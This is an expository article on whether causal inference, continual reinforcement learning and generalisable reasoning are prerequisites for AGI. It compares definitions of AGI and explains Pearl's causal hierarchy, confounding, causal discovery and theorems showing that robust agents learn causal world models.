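# Causal inference, continual reinforcement learning and generalisable reasoning as prerequisites for AGI

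## General intelligence and what it means for an ability to be a prerequisite

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with the breadth and adaptability of human intelligence. A chess program can beat any person at chess but do nothing else, whereas a general system could take up bookkeeping or an unfamiliar card game. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001, and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book.

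Breadth is separate from level of ability. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, counts those early models as AGI. Other people reserve the term for systems far beyond human ability. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test.

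Sceptics usually answer with a list of what is missing, and such lists now appear in explainers for general readers. The one in Business Today's *What is AGI and are we anywhere close to it?* includes understanding cause and effect, transferring knowledge to new areas, and adapting without retraining. These correspond roughly to three research topics. Causal inference is working out what would happen if someone changed something, as opposed to what tends to go together. Open umbrellas are a good sign that the street is wet, but opening umbrellas on a dry day would not make it wet. Continual reinforcement learning is learning from reward without ever stopping. For example, a courier keeps finding faster routes as roads close and customers move, without forgetting how to ride a bicycle. Generalisable reasoning is reasoning that carries over to problems unlike those already met, as when a guest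 in a rented flat works out how to use a washing machine with labels in a language they cannot read.

Longer lists of prerequisites include hierarchical planning, the ability to break a large task, such as moving house, into smaller tasks that can themselves be broken down. Long-term memory and reliability also appear often. Reliability matters because small error rates compound. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a hundred steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. Some researchers add the ability to learn how the physical world behaves by watching video. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, reported that the best models of October 2025 did only slightly better than chance at judging whether a filmed event was physically plausible.

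### How a language model is made

Most arguments about AGI now concern language models. A language model is a neural network, which is in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train it to predict text. The network receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the token that came next gets a slightly higher probability, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Predicting text well requires a good deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar, which is why training on this narrow task produces broad abilities.

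Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts a task, such as solving a mathematical problem or writing software, a scoring procedure rewards success, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the successful steps more likely. Unlike prediction, which trains a model to match what people have written, reward can lead it to solutions that nobody wrote down. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement attributes the model to years of research in both phases and in alignment, which means making a model behave as intended.

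A model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so anything new it learns about a task must fit into its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, cites a window of 400,000 tokens, or roughly 300,000 English words, for OpenAI's GPT-5 models. A model can learn a new rule or a user's preferences from the text in its window, and researchers call this in-context learning. It loses what it learned once that text is gone, unless the surrounding software, called the harness, saves notes and feeds them back in later.

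Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system is trained and those in which it is used. A reworded exam question is a mild case, and a game invented after training ended is a severe one. Most of the dispute about generalisation concerns severe cases.

### Three definitions of AGI

Whether AGI needs a given ability depends partly on what counts as AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard at "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its ten abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of human test results by grouping tests on which the same people do well. Each ability is worth ten points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

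| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's score of zero comes from everyday tests, such as recalling an address the user mentioned earlier in the day or summarising the end of a novel draft from the day before. These scores date from October 2025, almost a year before GPT-6 Astra, so they apply to an older generation of models.

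Read strictly, the profile makes all ten abilities necessary, because a score of 100 requires full marks in each. Khoja and Hiscott use a threshold of 95, which still rules out a system with no long-term memory, because the other nine abilities total at most 90. But the total alone is a poor guide. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system that retains nothing between sessions should be called generally intelligent, however high it scores on the other abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They describe a system with 90 points and no memory storage as having a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile.

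The profile covers the three candidate abilities unevenly. Generalisable reasoning is close to on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 lost half the points for induction and the single point for adaptation, a test in which the subject must infer a hidden sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong". Causal inference has no heading of its own but appears in items such as a question about dropping a glass bottle on concrete. Hendrycks and colleagues say memory storage measures continual learning, but their tests cover retaining facts, stories, preferences and procedures. None of them checks whether a system gets better at a task through reward. A full score for memory storage would therefore not establish continual *reinforcement* learning, and GPT-5's zero does not by itself show that the ability is absent.

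ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, instead uses a definition from François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which describes intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. This is roughly the ratio of the skill a system gains over a range of tasks to its priors (what it knew at the start) and experience (what it took in while learning). Tasks count for more when they differ more from what the system has met before. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at chess, one after two hundred games and the other after twenty million, a test of skill would rank them equal, but Chollet's measure would put the first far ahead. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, efficiency is the better measure because developers can give a system almost any level of skill with enough training data, which hides how well it generalises.

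ARC Prize's current definition of AGI, given in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, is a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition makes generalisation from little experience a prerequisite. It does not mention causal inference, but a learner that could not tell which of its actions had caused a change would waste many actions. The definition also does not specify whether a skill must last once acquired. However, "any skill" includes surgery and trial law, which take people years to learn, and learning over years may well require more than a context window. ARC-AGI-3 does not test learning over such long periods, as it consists of small puzzle games that human testers attempted at a rate of about one every ten minutes. ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI even though the model needed fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels.

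The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public, defines AGI economically. In the wave that the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers, AGI is a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each primarily non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

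This definition names no mental ability, so an ability is necessary only if the work cannot be done without it. Because the threshold is 90%, a system could lack an ability that matters to fewer than a tenth of the tasks in each occupation. But the threshold applies to every occupation, so a system that could not accumulate experience of particular clients would fail if even one profession depended heavily on it. The cost limit also applies to substitutes for a missing ability. A model with no lasting memory might do an accountant's job by rereading a client's whole correspondence before each reply. If the accountant costs $60 an hour, that method passes at $300 an hour and fails at $400.

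Supporters of the other two definitions criticise economic ones. ARC Prize calls automating most economically valuable work a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence, and Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone earns billions without being intelligent. The iPhone objection applies to definitions based on profit but barely to LEAP's, which no narrow product could meet. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that the term originally meant flexible competence under novelty, and that both economic and benchmark-based definitions weaken that meaning.

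The same system can count as AGI under one of these definitions but not another. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The paper used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check this claim against several families of definition. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on ability profiles or efficiency of skill acquisition, and it could not be judged under economic definitions without data on how far machines were replacing labour. More test results would not have resolved these differences, because the definitions measure different quantities.

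### What "prerequisite" can mean

An ability may be a prerequisite in the sense that no general agent of any kind could do without it. This is the strongest claim and the hardest to support, because it requires an argument that covers every possible agent, including ones built nothing like a brain. A list of current failures or a description of human psychology is not enough. Burnell and colleagues, who propose ten mental faculties as a yardstick for AGI, think some aspects of human cognition will probably turn out not to matter for machines. Language and reasoning, for example, may be related differently in humans and language models. People who lose their language through brain damage may still do mathematics and play chess, but according to Agüera y Arcas, linguistic and reasoning abilities are not cleanly separated in a language model.

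An ability may instead be necessary only to meet a particular definition of AGI. This is much easier to establish, since it follows from the definition's wording, but it tells us less. For example, long-term memory is a prerequisite for Hendrycks and colleagues because they include it in their list of the abilities that define AGI, and anyone who rejects the list can reject that conclusion.

Very often, though, people call something a prerequisite when they mean it is the next obstacle on the current path of research. Khoja and Hiscott use the idea this way when they sort the gaps in GPT-5's profile by the size of the advance needed to close each one. "Business as usual" is incremental engineering. A "standard breakthrough" is on the scale of the first reasoning models of 2024, which learned to work through a problem at length before answering. A "paradigm shift" is on the scale of pretrained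 Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They put nearly every gap under business as usual, and judged that only continual learning needed a breakthrough. Khoja helped write the definition they measured against, so he knew the standard well, but the sorting is their own judgement as of October 2025.

An ability can be necessary for AGI without being an obstacle to it today. Reading is necessary under the ability profile, but GPT-5 already has full marks for it. Continual learning might be an obstacle today without being necessary for every general agent, if very long contexts and saved notes could replace it. Hendrycks and colleagues think they can't, because the method is expensive to run and breaks down over days or weeks of accumulated material. That is an empirical claim about a technology that changes every few months. The distinction matters most for forecasts,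 because a necessary ability won't delay AGI if systems already have it or are about to get it.

### Built in or learned

Engineers may have to design a missing ability, or it may emerge, meaning that it appears in training without anyone building it in. When ARC Prize launched in 2024, it held that greater scale would not give language models the ability to learn new skills, and that the field needed new architectures or algorithms. Two years later, it observed GPT-6 Astra playing unfamiliar games and writing its own algebraic shorthand for the objects, the rules and the moves still to make. This counts against the idea that someone must build the handling of symbols and rules into a system by hand, which is a stronger claim than ARC Prize's. It does not quite refute ARC Prize's claim, because training models by reinforcement learning to reason at length changes the algorithm as well as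 the scale.

Burnell and colleagues judge a system by what it accomplishes, not how, so the origin of an ability does not affect whether they would count the system as AGI. But it greatly affects what researchers have to do. In-context learning can improve as a by-product of ordinary training, whereas a model's weights will change after release only if developers build software to update them. One option is the small add-on module that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, which would continually adjust the weights to incorporate the model's experience.

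## What causal inference requires beyond prediction

Predicting what will happen is different from working out what an action would change. Suppose a hospital has records on 1,000 patients, half with a severe form of an illness and half with a mild form. Doctors gave a drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones.

| Patients | Took the drug | Of whom recovered | Did not take it | Of whom recovered |
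|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 360 (72%) |

If we know only whether a patient took the drug, the best prediction is the recovery rate in the bottom row, 58% with the drug and 72% without. But recovery is ten percentage points higher with the drug in both groups, so a doctor who read the totals as the drug's effect would mistakenly stop prescribing it. The overall rate is lower with the drug because doctors gave it mostly to people who were less likely to recover anyway. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

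### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about cause and effect into three levels. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) links these levels to seeing, doing and imagining.

Association concerns what observing one thing implies about another. The 58% is an association, written P(recovery | drug), the probability of recovery among patients who took the drug.

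Intervention concerns what would happen if someone set a variable from outside. P(recovery | do(drug)) is the probability of recovery if every patient received the drug, regardless of what their doctor would have chosen.

A counterfactual is about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. For example, if a severely ill patient took the drug and recovered, would she have recovered without it? The question combines what happened to her with a hypothetical in which she did not take the drug.

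Most machine learning works with associations. An image classifier estimates the probability that a picture contains a dog, given its pixels. With enough data such estimates become very accurate, but only while conditions stay the same.

### Structural causal models and the do-operator

A structural causal model contains a rule for each variable in a system. The rule sets the variable's value from its direct causes and from background factors that the model leaves unexplained. The model also specifies how likely each combination of background factors is. The drug example has three variables, severity (S), the drug (X) and recovery (Y), and three rules:

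- S := U_S
- X := f(S, U_X)
- Y := g(S, X, U_Y)

Here U_S determines who falls severely ill, U_X covers whatever else influences the doctor's decision, and U_Y covers everything else about a patient that affects recovery, such as their genes. The sign ":=" means that the right side determines the left, not the reverse. A change in severity can change recovery, but curing a patient does not change how ill they were when they arrived.

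A causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, which here gives S → X, S → Y and X → Y. The graph shows which variables influence which, but not the form of the rules. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that most of the assumptions are in the missing arrows. For example, having no arrow from X to S means that the drug had no effect on the severity in the records.

The do-operator represents an intervention by replacing a rule. The intervention do(X = 1) replaces the doctor's rule for X with the constant 1, so every patient gets the drug, and leaves the other two rules unchanged. In the graph, this removes the arrow from S to X. A randomised trial removes the same arrow in practice by assigning the drug by coin flip.

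This only makes sense if one rule can change while the others stay the same. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) call this the principle of independent causal mechanisms in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, and illustrate it with weather stations. Austria and Switzerland have stations at different altitudes, so their temperature records differ, but altitude affects temperature in nearly the same way in both countries. Similarly, suppose a second hospital has the same mix of patients but its doctors prescribe the drug at random. Its totals would be 70% recovery with the drug and 60% without, so a system that had learned the first hospital's totals would predict badly there. The recovery rates for severe and mild patients would still hold. This stability under distribution shift is the main reason to think a general agent might need a causal model.

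### Calculating an effect from records

The probability of any combination of severity, treatment and outcome is a product with one factor per rule:

P(S, X, Y) = P(S) × P(X | S) × P(Y | S, X)

To find what would happen under do(X = x), delete the factor for X and set X to x wherever it still appears. This is the truncated factorisation formula:

P(S, Y | do(X = x)) = P(S) × P(Y | S, X = x)

Summing over the severe and mild groups then gives the probability of recovery, which is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70% with the drug and 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 80% = 60% without it. The raw comparison uses the same four recovery rates but weights them differently. Severe cases make up 80% of the patients who took the drug, so the recovery rate among those patients is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%.

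Severity is a confounder, a common cause of treatment and outcome. It creates what Pearl calls a back-door path, a route between the drug and recovery that starts with an arrow pointing *into* the drug (X ← S → Y). This path produces an association between the drug and recovery that is not an effect of the drug. The calculation above, called back-door adjustment, blocks the path by comparing patients of equal severity. Bareinboim and colleagues show that if the graph includes every common cause, records alone are enough to calculate the effect of any intervention. They add that real cases seldom meet this condition. When common causes are hidden, the graph and the records are only sometimes enough to determine an effect.

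*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic where nobody records age. Its doctors give one treatment to all the older patients and another to everyone else. With one choice of numbers, the older patients' treatment has a recorded recovery rate of 0%, against 25% for the other, although it would cure 40% of the whole population and the other would cure 20%. Recording age would not fix this, because the records would still include no younger patients who received the older patients' treatment.

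Adjusting for more variables can introduce bias. Suppose the hospital calls back every patient who took the drug and every patient who failed to recover, and a researcher studies only the patients who came back. The untreated patients in this sample were called back because they failed to recover, so the drug appears to raise recovery from 0% to 58%. Splitting the sample by severity does not remove the bias, because the drug still appears to raise recovery from 0% to 50% among severe patients and from 0% to 90% among mild ones. The call-back is a collider, a variable with arrows pointing into it from two others. Ignoring a collider does no harm, but selecting on it or adjusting for it creates an association that is not due to the drug's effect.

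The choice of adjustment therefore depends on the graph, and analysts cannot always infer the graph from the records. Suppose doctors had prescribed the drug at random, and "severe" was the result of a test done *after* treatment, when the drug itself had pushed many patients into that category. The table could be identical, but severity would now be part of how the drug acts, so adjusting for it would hide some of the harm. The raw comparison would be correct, and the drug really would cut recovery from 72% to 58%. To choose between these two accounts, the analyst has to know when the test took place.

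### What a perfect trial cannot settle

Now suppose the hospital runs a randomised trial on severe patients, large enough that we can ignore chance. Half of those who get the drug recover, compared with 40% of those who do not. What share of severe patients recover *only because of* the drug?

The trial does not establish the obvious answer of 10%, because each patient would respond in one of four ways, and very different mixtures of the four produce the same trial result.

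| How a severe patient would respond | Mixture A | Mixture B |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers with or without the drug | 40% | 0% |
| Recovers only with the drug | 10% | 50% |
| Recovers only without the drug | 0% | 40% |
| Does not recover either way | 50% | 10% |
| Total recovering if all take the drug | 50% | 50% |
| Total recovering if none take it | 40% | 40% |

Suppose that in a trial, 50% of patients recover with a drug and 40% recover without it. Two different mixtures of patients could produce these rates. In mixture A, the drug saves 10% of patients and hurts nobody. In mixture B, it saves 50% and prevents 40% from recovering. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived exact limits on the share of patients who recover only because of the drug. This share is at least the difference between the two recovery rates (50% − 40% = 10%) and at most the smaller of the recovery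 rate with the drug (50%) and the failure rate without it (60%). It is therefore between 10% and 50%, and enrolling more patients cannot narrow the range, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

Extra assumptions can narrow the range. If the drug never prevents a recovery, the answer is exactly 10%, but the trial cannot confirm that assumption because mixture B would give the same figures. Partial knowledge of the causal graph sometimes also narrows it, as *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows.

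The uncertainty is even wider for an individual. If a patient with severe disease took the drug in the trial and recovered, the probability that she would not have recovered without it lies between 20% (mixture A) and 100% (mixture B). Lawsuits over harmful exposures depend on this kind of probability. According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often assigned responsibility when an exposure at least doubles the risk of a disease. If there is no confounding, doubling the risk means the probability that the exposure was necessary for the harm is at least 50%, and it could be much higher.

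Experiments can answer some counterfactual questions. In *Counterfactual Realizability*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) work out which counterfactual distributions an experimenter can sample from directly. Researchers had commonly believed that this was impossible for any of them. For instance, researchers running a drug trial could ask each patient's doctor to write down their preferred treatment before a coin flip decides the real one. This would show how the drug works in patients who would normally have gone without it. It would not distinguish mixture A from mixture B, because that would require observing both outcomes in the same person.

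A complete structural causal model is enough to answer such questions. We infer the patient's background factors from what happened, change the treatment while holding those factors fixed, and work out the new outcome. Bareinboim and colleagues apply this method to a model of a drug whose effect depends on a patient's natural resistance to a disease. In the records, 74% of treated patients survive against 32% of untreated ones, yet only 25% would survive if everyone took the drug, compared with 40% if nobody did. The drug would have saved only about 2% of the untreated patients who died and would have killed almost 90% of the untreated patients who survived, so the doctors in this model were right to withhold it. Neither the records nor a trial would normally be enough to work out these last two percentages, because each is compatible with many models.

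### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this problem arises in almost every structural causal model. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that information from one level does not fix all the answers at the levels above it. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being an exception. The step from association to intervention has no exceptions. For the step from intervention to counterfactuals, one exception is a lamp that is on exactly when its switch is on. Experiments on the switch settle every counterfactual about the lamp, because no unexplained background factor remains.

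The theorem rules out a general method for drawing causal conclusions from observational data without assumptions, however much data or computing power is available. Even a neural network that modelled the hospital's records perfectly could not determine from them whether the drug raises recovery by 10 points or lowers it by 14, because the records would be the same in either case. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) includes the need for further assumptions in its description of the field.

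Causal inference is still possible under the theorem, as Bareinboim and colleagues stress, because assumptions such as a causal graph can supply what the data lack. The theorem also applies to people as much as to machines, so it cannot by itself show that human intelligence has something that AI systems can't acquire. It also doesn't settle what a language model can learn by predicting text, because the text includes reports of drug trials, repair manuals and explanations of how engines work, all of which carry information about interventions. An AI agent that can act may also run its own experiments. The theorem would apply fully to a system that saw only passive records and had no other knowledge.

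### Discovering the graph

Back-door adjustment starts from a known causal graph and records of the relevant variables. Causal discovery is harder because it has to recover the graph itself from a table of measurements, although someone has already chosen and named the variables.

Causal discovery methods often look for patterns of independence. Suppose a drug affects recovery only by lowering blood pressure (drug → blood pressure → recovery). The drug and recovery will be associated, but not among patients with the same blood pressure. Reversing both arrows produces the same pattern, and so does making blood pressure a common cause of the other two. Graphs that share all their independence patterns form a Markov equivalence class, and they can't be told apart by independence tests. A collider produces a different pattern, because its two causes can be unrelated in the full data but become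 associated when the analyst holds the collider fixed. This makes colliders some of the best clues for discovering a graph, although holding them fixed can bias estimates of causal effects.

*Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) lists several assumptions that this approach needs. The data must include every common cause of the measured variables, and the graph's arrows must not form loops. The data must show every independence that the graph implies. They must also show no other independences, a condition called faithfulness. A drug that raised blood pressure through one route and lowered it equally through another would violate faithfulness, because it would look unrelated to blood pressure despite affecting it.

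Even when all this holds, the result may be several graphs, and so several possible effects. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) makes this point about PC, a standard algorithm based on independence tests. In the hospital's records, every pair of variables is associated even when the third is held fixed, so independence tests cannot rule out any of the six ways to orient the three arrows without a loop. These six graphs imply three different effects of the drug on recovery: a gain of 10 points, a loss of 14 points, or none. Knowing that treatment came before recovery rules out the last but not the other two.

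Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, tested a more extreme case. They generated data from chains of 50 variables without colliders. Fifty graphs fit each chain equally well, since any variable could be the starting point from which the arrows spread outwards. The FLOP method found which variables were linked but could only orient the arrows at random. It lost to DirectLiNGAM, which also uses the shape of the noise distribution to infer direction. On random graphs with colliders, FLOP beat DirectLiNGAM, even though the data met all of DirectLiNGAM's assumptions. Kugler and colleagues conclude that researchers often choose between untestable assumptions by convention, and that benchmarks can implicitly favour one choice over another.

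Better data reduce the dependence on such assumptions. Observing a system under different conditions helps, because a change in one mechanism usually leaves the others unchanged. Experiments help more. For example, forcing patients to take the drug and checking whether the severity of their illness changes would establish the direction of that arrow.

### Learning which variables to use

Schölkopf and colleagues observe that most research on causality takes the variables as given. A camera, however, records millions of pixel values, and pixels make poor causal variables. When a finger knocks over a cube, only two things move, but thousands of pixels change. If the camera turns slightly, nearly every pixel changes although nothing in the scene has moved. Causal representation learning aims to find the variables behind such data, for example the positions of the finger and the cube, and the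 mechanisms that connect them.

It is the hardest of the three tasks because errors here undermine every later step. Suppose a machine infers severity from scans of the 1,000 patients and gets it wrong for one patient in five, at random. Adjusting for the inferred severity gives recovery rates of 61% with the drug and 69% without it. The drug still looks harmful, even though the formula is correct and the graph is correct for true severity.

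Collecting more scans of the same kind may not help the machine find the right variables. Suppose two independent hidden quantities follow the same bell curve and together determine an image. Their sum and difference, suitably rescaled, are also independent and follow the same bell curve, so a network can generate the same images from either pair. The images don't show which pair's quantities an intervention could change one at a time. Researchers have proved that separating hidden factors is impossible in general without assumptions about both the model and the data, according to the review in *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (2025).

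Methods that recover hidden variables therefore need richer data. One result in the same review requires observational data plus two separate interventions on every hidden variable, each fixing the variable regardless of its causes. Other methods that *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) surveys use pairs of observations from before and after an intervention, or sequences over time with a record of what someone changed. In the simplest successful case, the machine recovers each variable but not its name or scale. For instance, it might learn a quantity that rises and falls with temperature without calling it temperature or using degrees.

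These guarantees usually assume unlimited data, and the results are also hard to check. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) tested the standard metrics for comparing learned variables with the true ones and found that each fails in at least one common setting. The right variables also depend on the task. A robot clearing a table can treat a cup as one object, but a robot repairing the cup needs to represent its handle separately.

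Causal inference is easier from text than from pixels in one respect, because words such as "drug", "severity" and "recovery" already name candidate variables, and writers often state which causes which. But a language model gets these variables and claims second-hand, and "severe" may mean a test score in one hospital and a doctor's impression in another. Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026) note in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* that writers mark causes with phrases such as "lead to" but rarely mention that two events were unrelated. A model can use variables that doctors spent decades refining when the illness is familiar, but it would have to find the variables itself for a problem that nobody has yet described.

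## Whether a general agent must have a causal model

In 2018 most machine learning systems learned by adjusting their parameters to fit observed data. Pearl (2018) argued in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* that a system that learned only this way could never reach human-level intelligence.

Pearl argued that observed data alone cannot answer questions about interventions or counterfactuals, and that neither more data nor a different training objective would help. This limit applies to deep networks as much as to simple curve fitting. Human-level intelligence includes answering such questions. People can think through what would happen if a government banned cigarettes, for example, even if they have never seen a ban. Pearl attributed the speed of human progress to this ability: evolution took millions of years to give eagles their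 eyesight, but people developed eyeglasses and telescopes in about a thousand. He added that a system needs a causal model to cope with a changed environment, because associations do not reveal which mechanisms have changed. He concluded that human-level AI requires data combined with a model of reality, and proposed giving learning machines tools for causal reasoning.

The claim about observation is sound because it follows from the causal hierarchy theorem. It is also hard to imagine a general intelligence that could not plan, and planning requires predicting the effects of actions. However, Pearl himself notes that children learn the effects of interventions by playing with things. An agent trained by reinforcement learning does much the same when it acts and records what follows, so the impossibility claim does not apply to it. Pearl also concludes that if a system needs a causal model,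 engineers must supply the tools for one. This step needs a separate argument, because a system might acquire the model in training.

### The theorem of Richens and Everitt

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) asked what must be true of any agent that copes well with change, however its developers built or trained it. Researchers had already worked out what causal knowledge an agent needs if all its assumptions about the world are causal. But neural networks have other built-in tendencies, such as a preference for simple patterns, which might have let them cope with change without that knowledge.

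The setting is a single decision. An agent observes some features of its environment, chooses an action and receives a score. Its regret is the gap between the best achievable average score and its own. The environment then changes through local interventions, which fix a variable at some value or alter it by a rule that depends only on its own value, such as adding ten or swapping yes and no. The change can also be a mixture of interventions, each applied with some probability. The agent knows which change has occurred but cannot retrain. For example, a doctor might move to a ward where all the patients have received a treatment that is new to her, and have to judge straight away which of them are most at risk.

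Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent has zero regret under every mixture of local interventions, its choices determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that influences the score, including variables the agent never observes. If the regret is small but not zero, the choices determine an approximate causal model. The model's errors grow linearly with the regret, and it may omit weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to work out low-regret choices under all these interventions, so coping with the interventions takes the same information as knowing the causal model.

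A small case shows how behaviour can reveal a model. An agent guesses whether a variable Y is 0 or 1 and scores a point if it is right. Left alone, Y equals 1 with probability 0.2, so the agent guesses 0. Now suppose someone sets Y to 1 in a fraction p of cases, and the agent knows p. The probability that Y equals 1 becomes

p + (1 − p) × 0.2 = 0.2 + 0.8p

A perfect agent switches its guess to 1 when this passes one half, at p = 0.375. An observer who did not know the 0.2 could raise p gradually, note where the guess flips, and calculate

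P(Y = 1) = (0.5 − p) / (1 − p) = 0.125 / 0.625 = 0.2

An imperfect agent may flip too early or too late. If its regret never exceeds 0.05 points per guess, it must flip between p = 0.344 and p = 0.406, so the observer's estimate will be between 0.16 and 0.24. Halving that limit narrows the range to between 0.18 and 0.22.

The same method reveals causal links. Suppose records show that a second variable, X, is associated with Y. The observer repeats the test with X fixed at 0 and then at 1. If the guess flips at 0.375 when X is 0 and at about 0.167 when X is 1, then setting X to 1 raises the probability that Y equals 1 from 0.2 to 0.4, so X influences Y. If Y influenced X instead, or a hidden factor drove both, fixing X would not move the flip point. Records of X and Y alone could not have distinguished these cases. *Summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains that the full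 proof starts with the variables that directly affect the score and works back to their causes, then to the causes of those.

The theorem holds only if some change in the environment alters the best decision. If one decision were always best, an agent could perform well under every change without knowing anything about the environment. The theorem applies to "almost all" environments, which excludes finely balanced ones where a variable affects the spread of the scores but never their average. It also covers only changes that interventions can produce, which excludes the arrival of a new variable.

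The most restrictive condition is that the agent's decision must not affect the parts of the environment that determine its score. Diagnosing a tumour from a scan meets this condition because the diagnosis does not change the tumour, but most robotics and reinforcement learning tasks do not meet it. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to these tasks, since they used the condition mainly to simplify their proofs.

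### Agents that change their environment

In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved a version of the theorem for agents whose actions do affect their environment. They also identified conditions under which one robust agent is enough to recover the full causal model and work out the best choices for every other agent in the same environment.

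Their workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, uses a garden sprinkler to illustrate the problem. The sprinkler's controller is rewarded when the grass is wet but penalised for using water. It is given the month, which affects the chance of rain, and rain also wets the grass. The paper's algorithm can recover how the month affects rain from the controller's choices, but the observer must already know how the sprinkler and the rain wet the grass. In general, the observer needs to know in advance which variables the action affects directly, and how. The algorithm also requires a perfect agent, though Ceriscioli and Mohan were still working on the case of small regret.

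Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that act over many steps. They vary the goal instead of the environment. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which state it is in and can reach any state from any other, and that the probabilities of each action's outcomes in a given state never change. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between sequences. For example, a robot might have to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger.

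Let P be the probability that a particular action leads from one state to another. Suppose an agent can handle goals with up to n sub-goals, and achieves each goal at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would. Richens and colleagues prove that its choices determine P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 50% and the agent achieves goals with up to 101 sub-goals at least half as often as an optimal agent would, the error is at most 10 percentage points. With up to 401 sub-goals, it is at most 5. So even an agent that often fails must have an accurate world model if it can pursue goals with enough sub-goals.

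The proof resembles the guessing game. For example, a robot that will try a sticky door 100 times may aim for the door to open at most r times or more than r times, and its actions show which goal it has chosen. As r rises, a perfect robot switches from the second goal to the first when r reaches the median number of openings, and that median reveals how likely the door is to open on each try.

This result does not apply to agents whose goals all concern only the next state. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to reach its goal, but not how likely. A robot choosing between two doors would pick the left one whether the left opened 90% of the time and the right 10%, or the left 51% and the right 49%. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent, even a perfect one, cannot usefully narrow down any of the probabilities.

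The world model in this theorem is also less than a full causal model. Suppose pressing a button starts a motor and a fan together. An agent can predict both effects, and use the button for any goal, without knowing whether the motor drives the fan. It would need to know this only if someone removed the motor. Pursuing new goals in a familiar environment therefore requires less causal knowledge than coping with a changed environment.

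### Whether real agents are robust enough

No person copes well with every possible change to every relevant variable, and no common definition of AGI requires a machine to. The 2024 theorem therefore does not show that human-level AI needs a complete causal model. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to a smaller set of changes must still have learned part of the model, but they did not prove how much. An AGI would need the most complete model under a definition like ARC Prize's, which covers any skill a human can acquire, because it would face a very wide range of changes.

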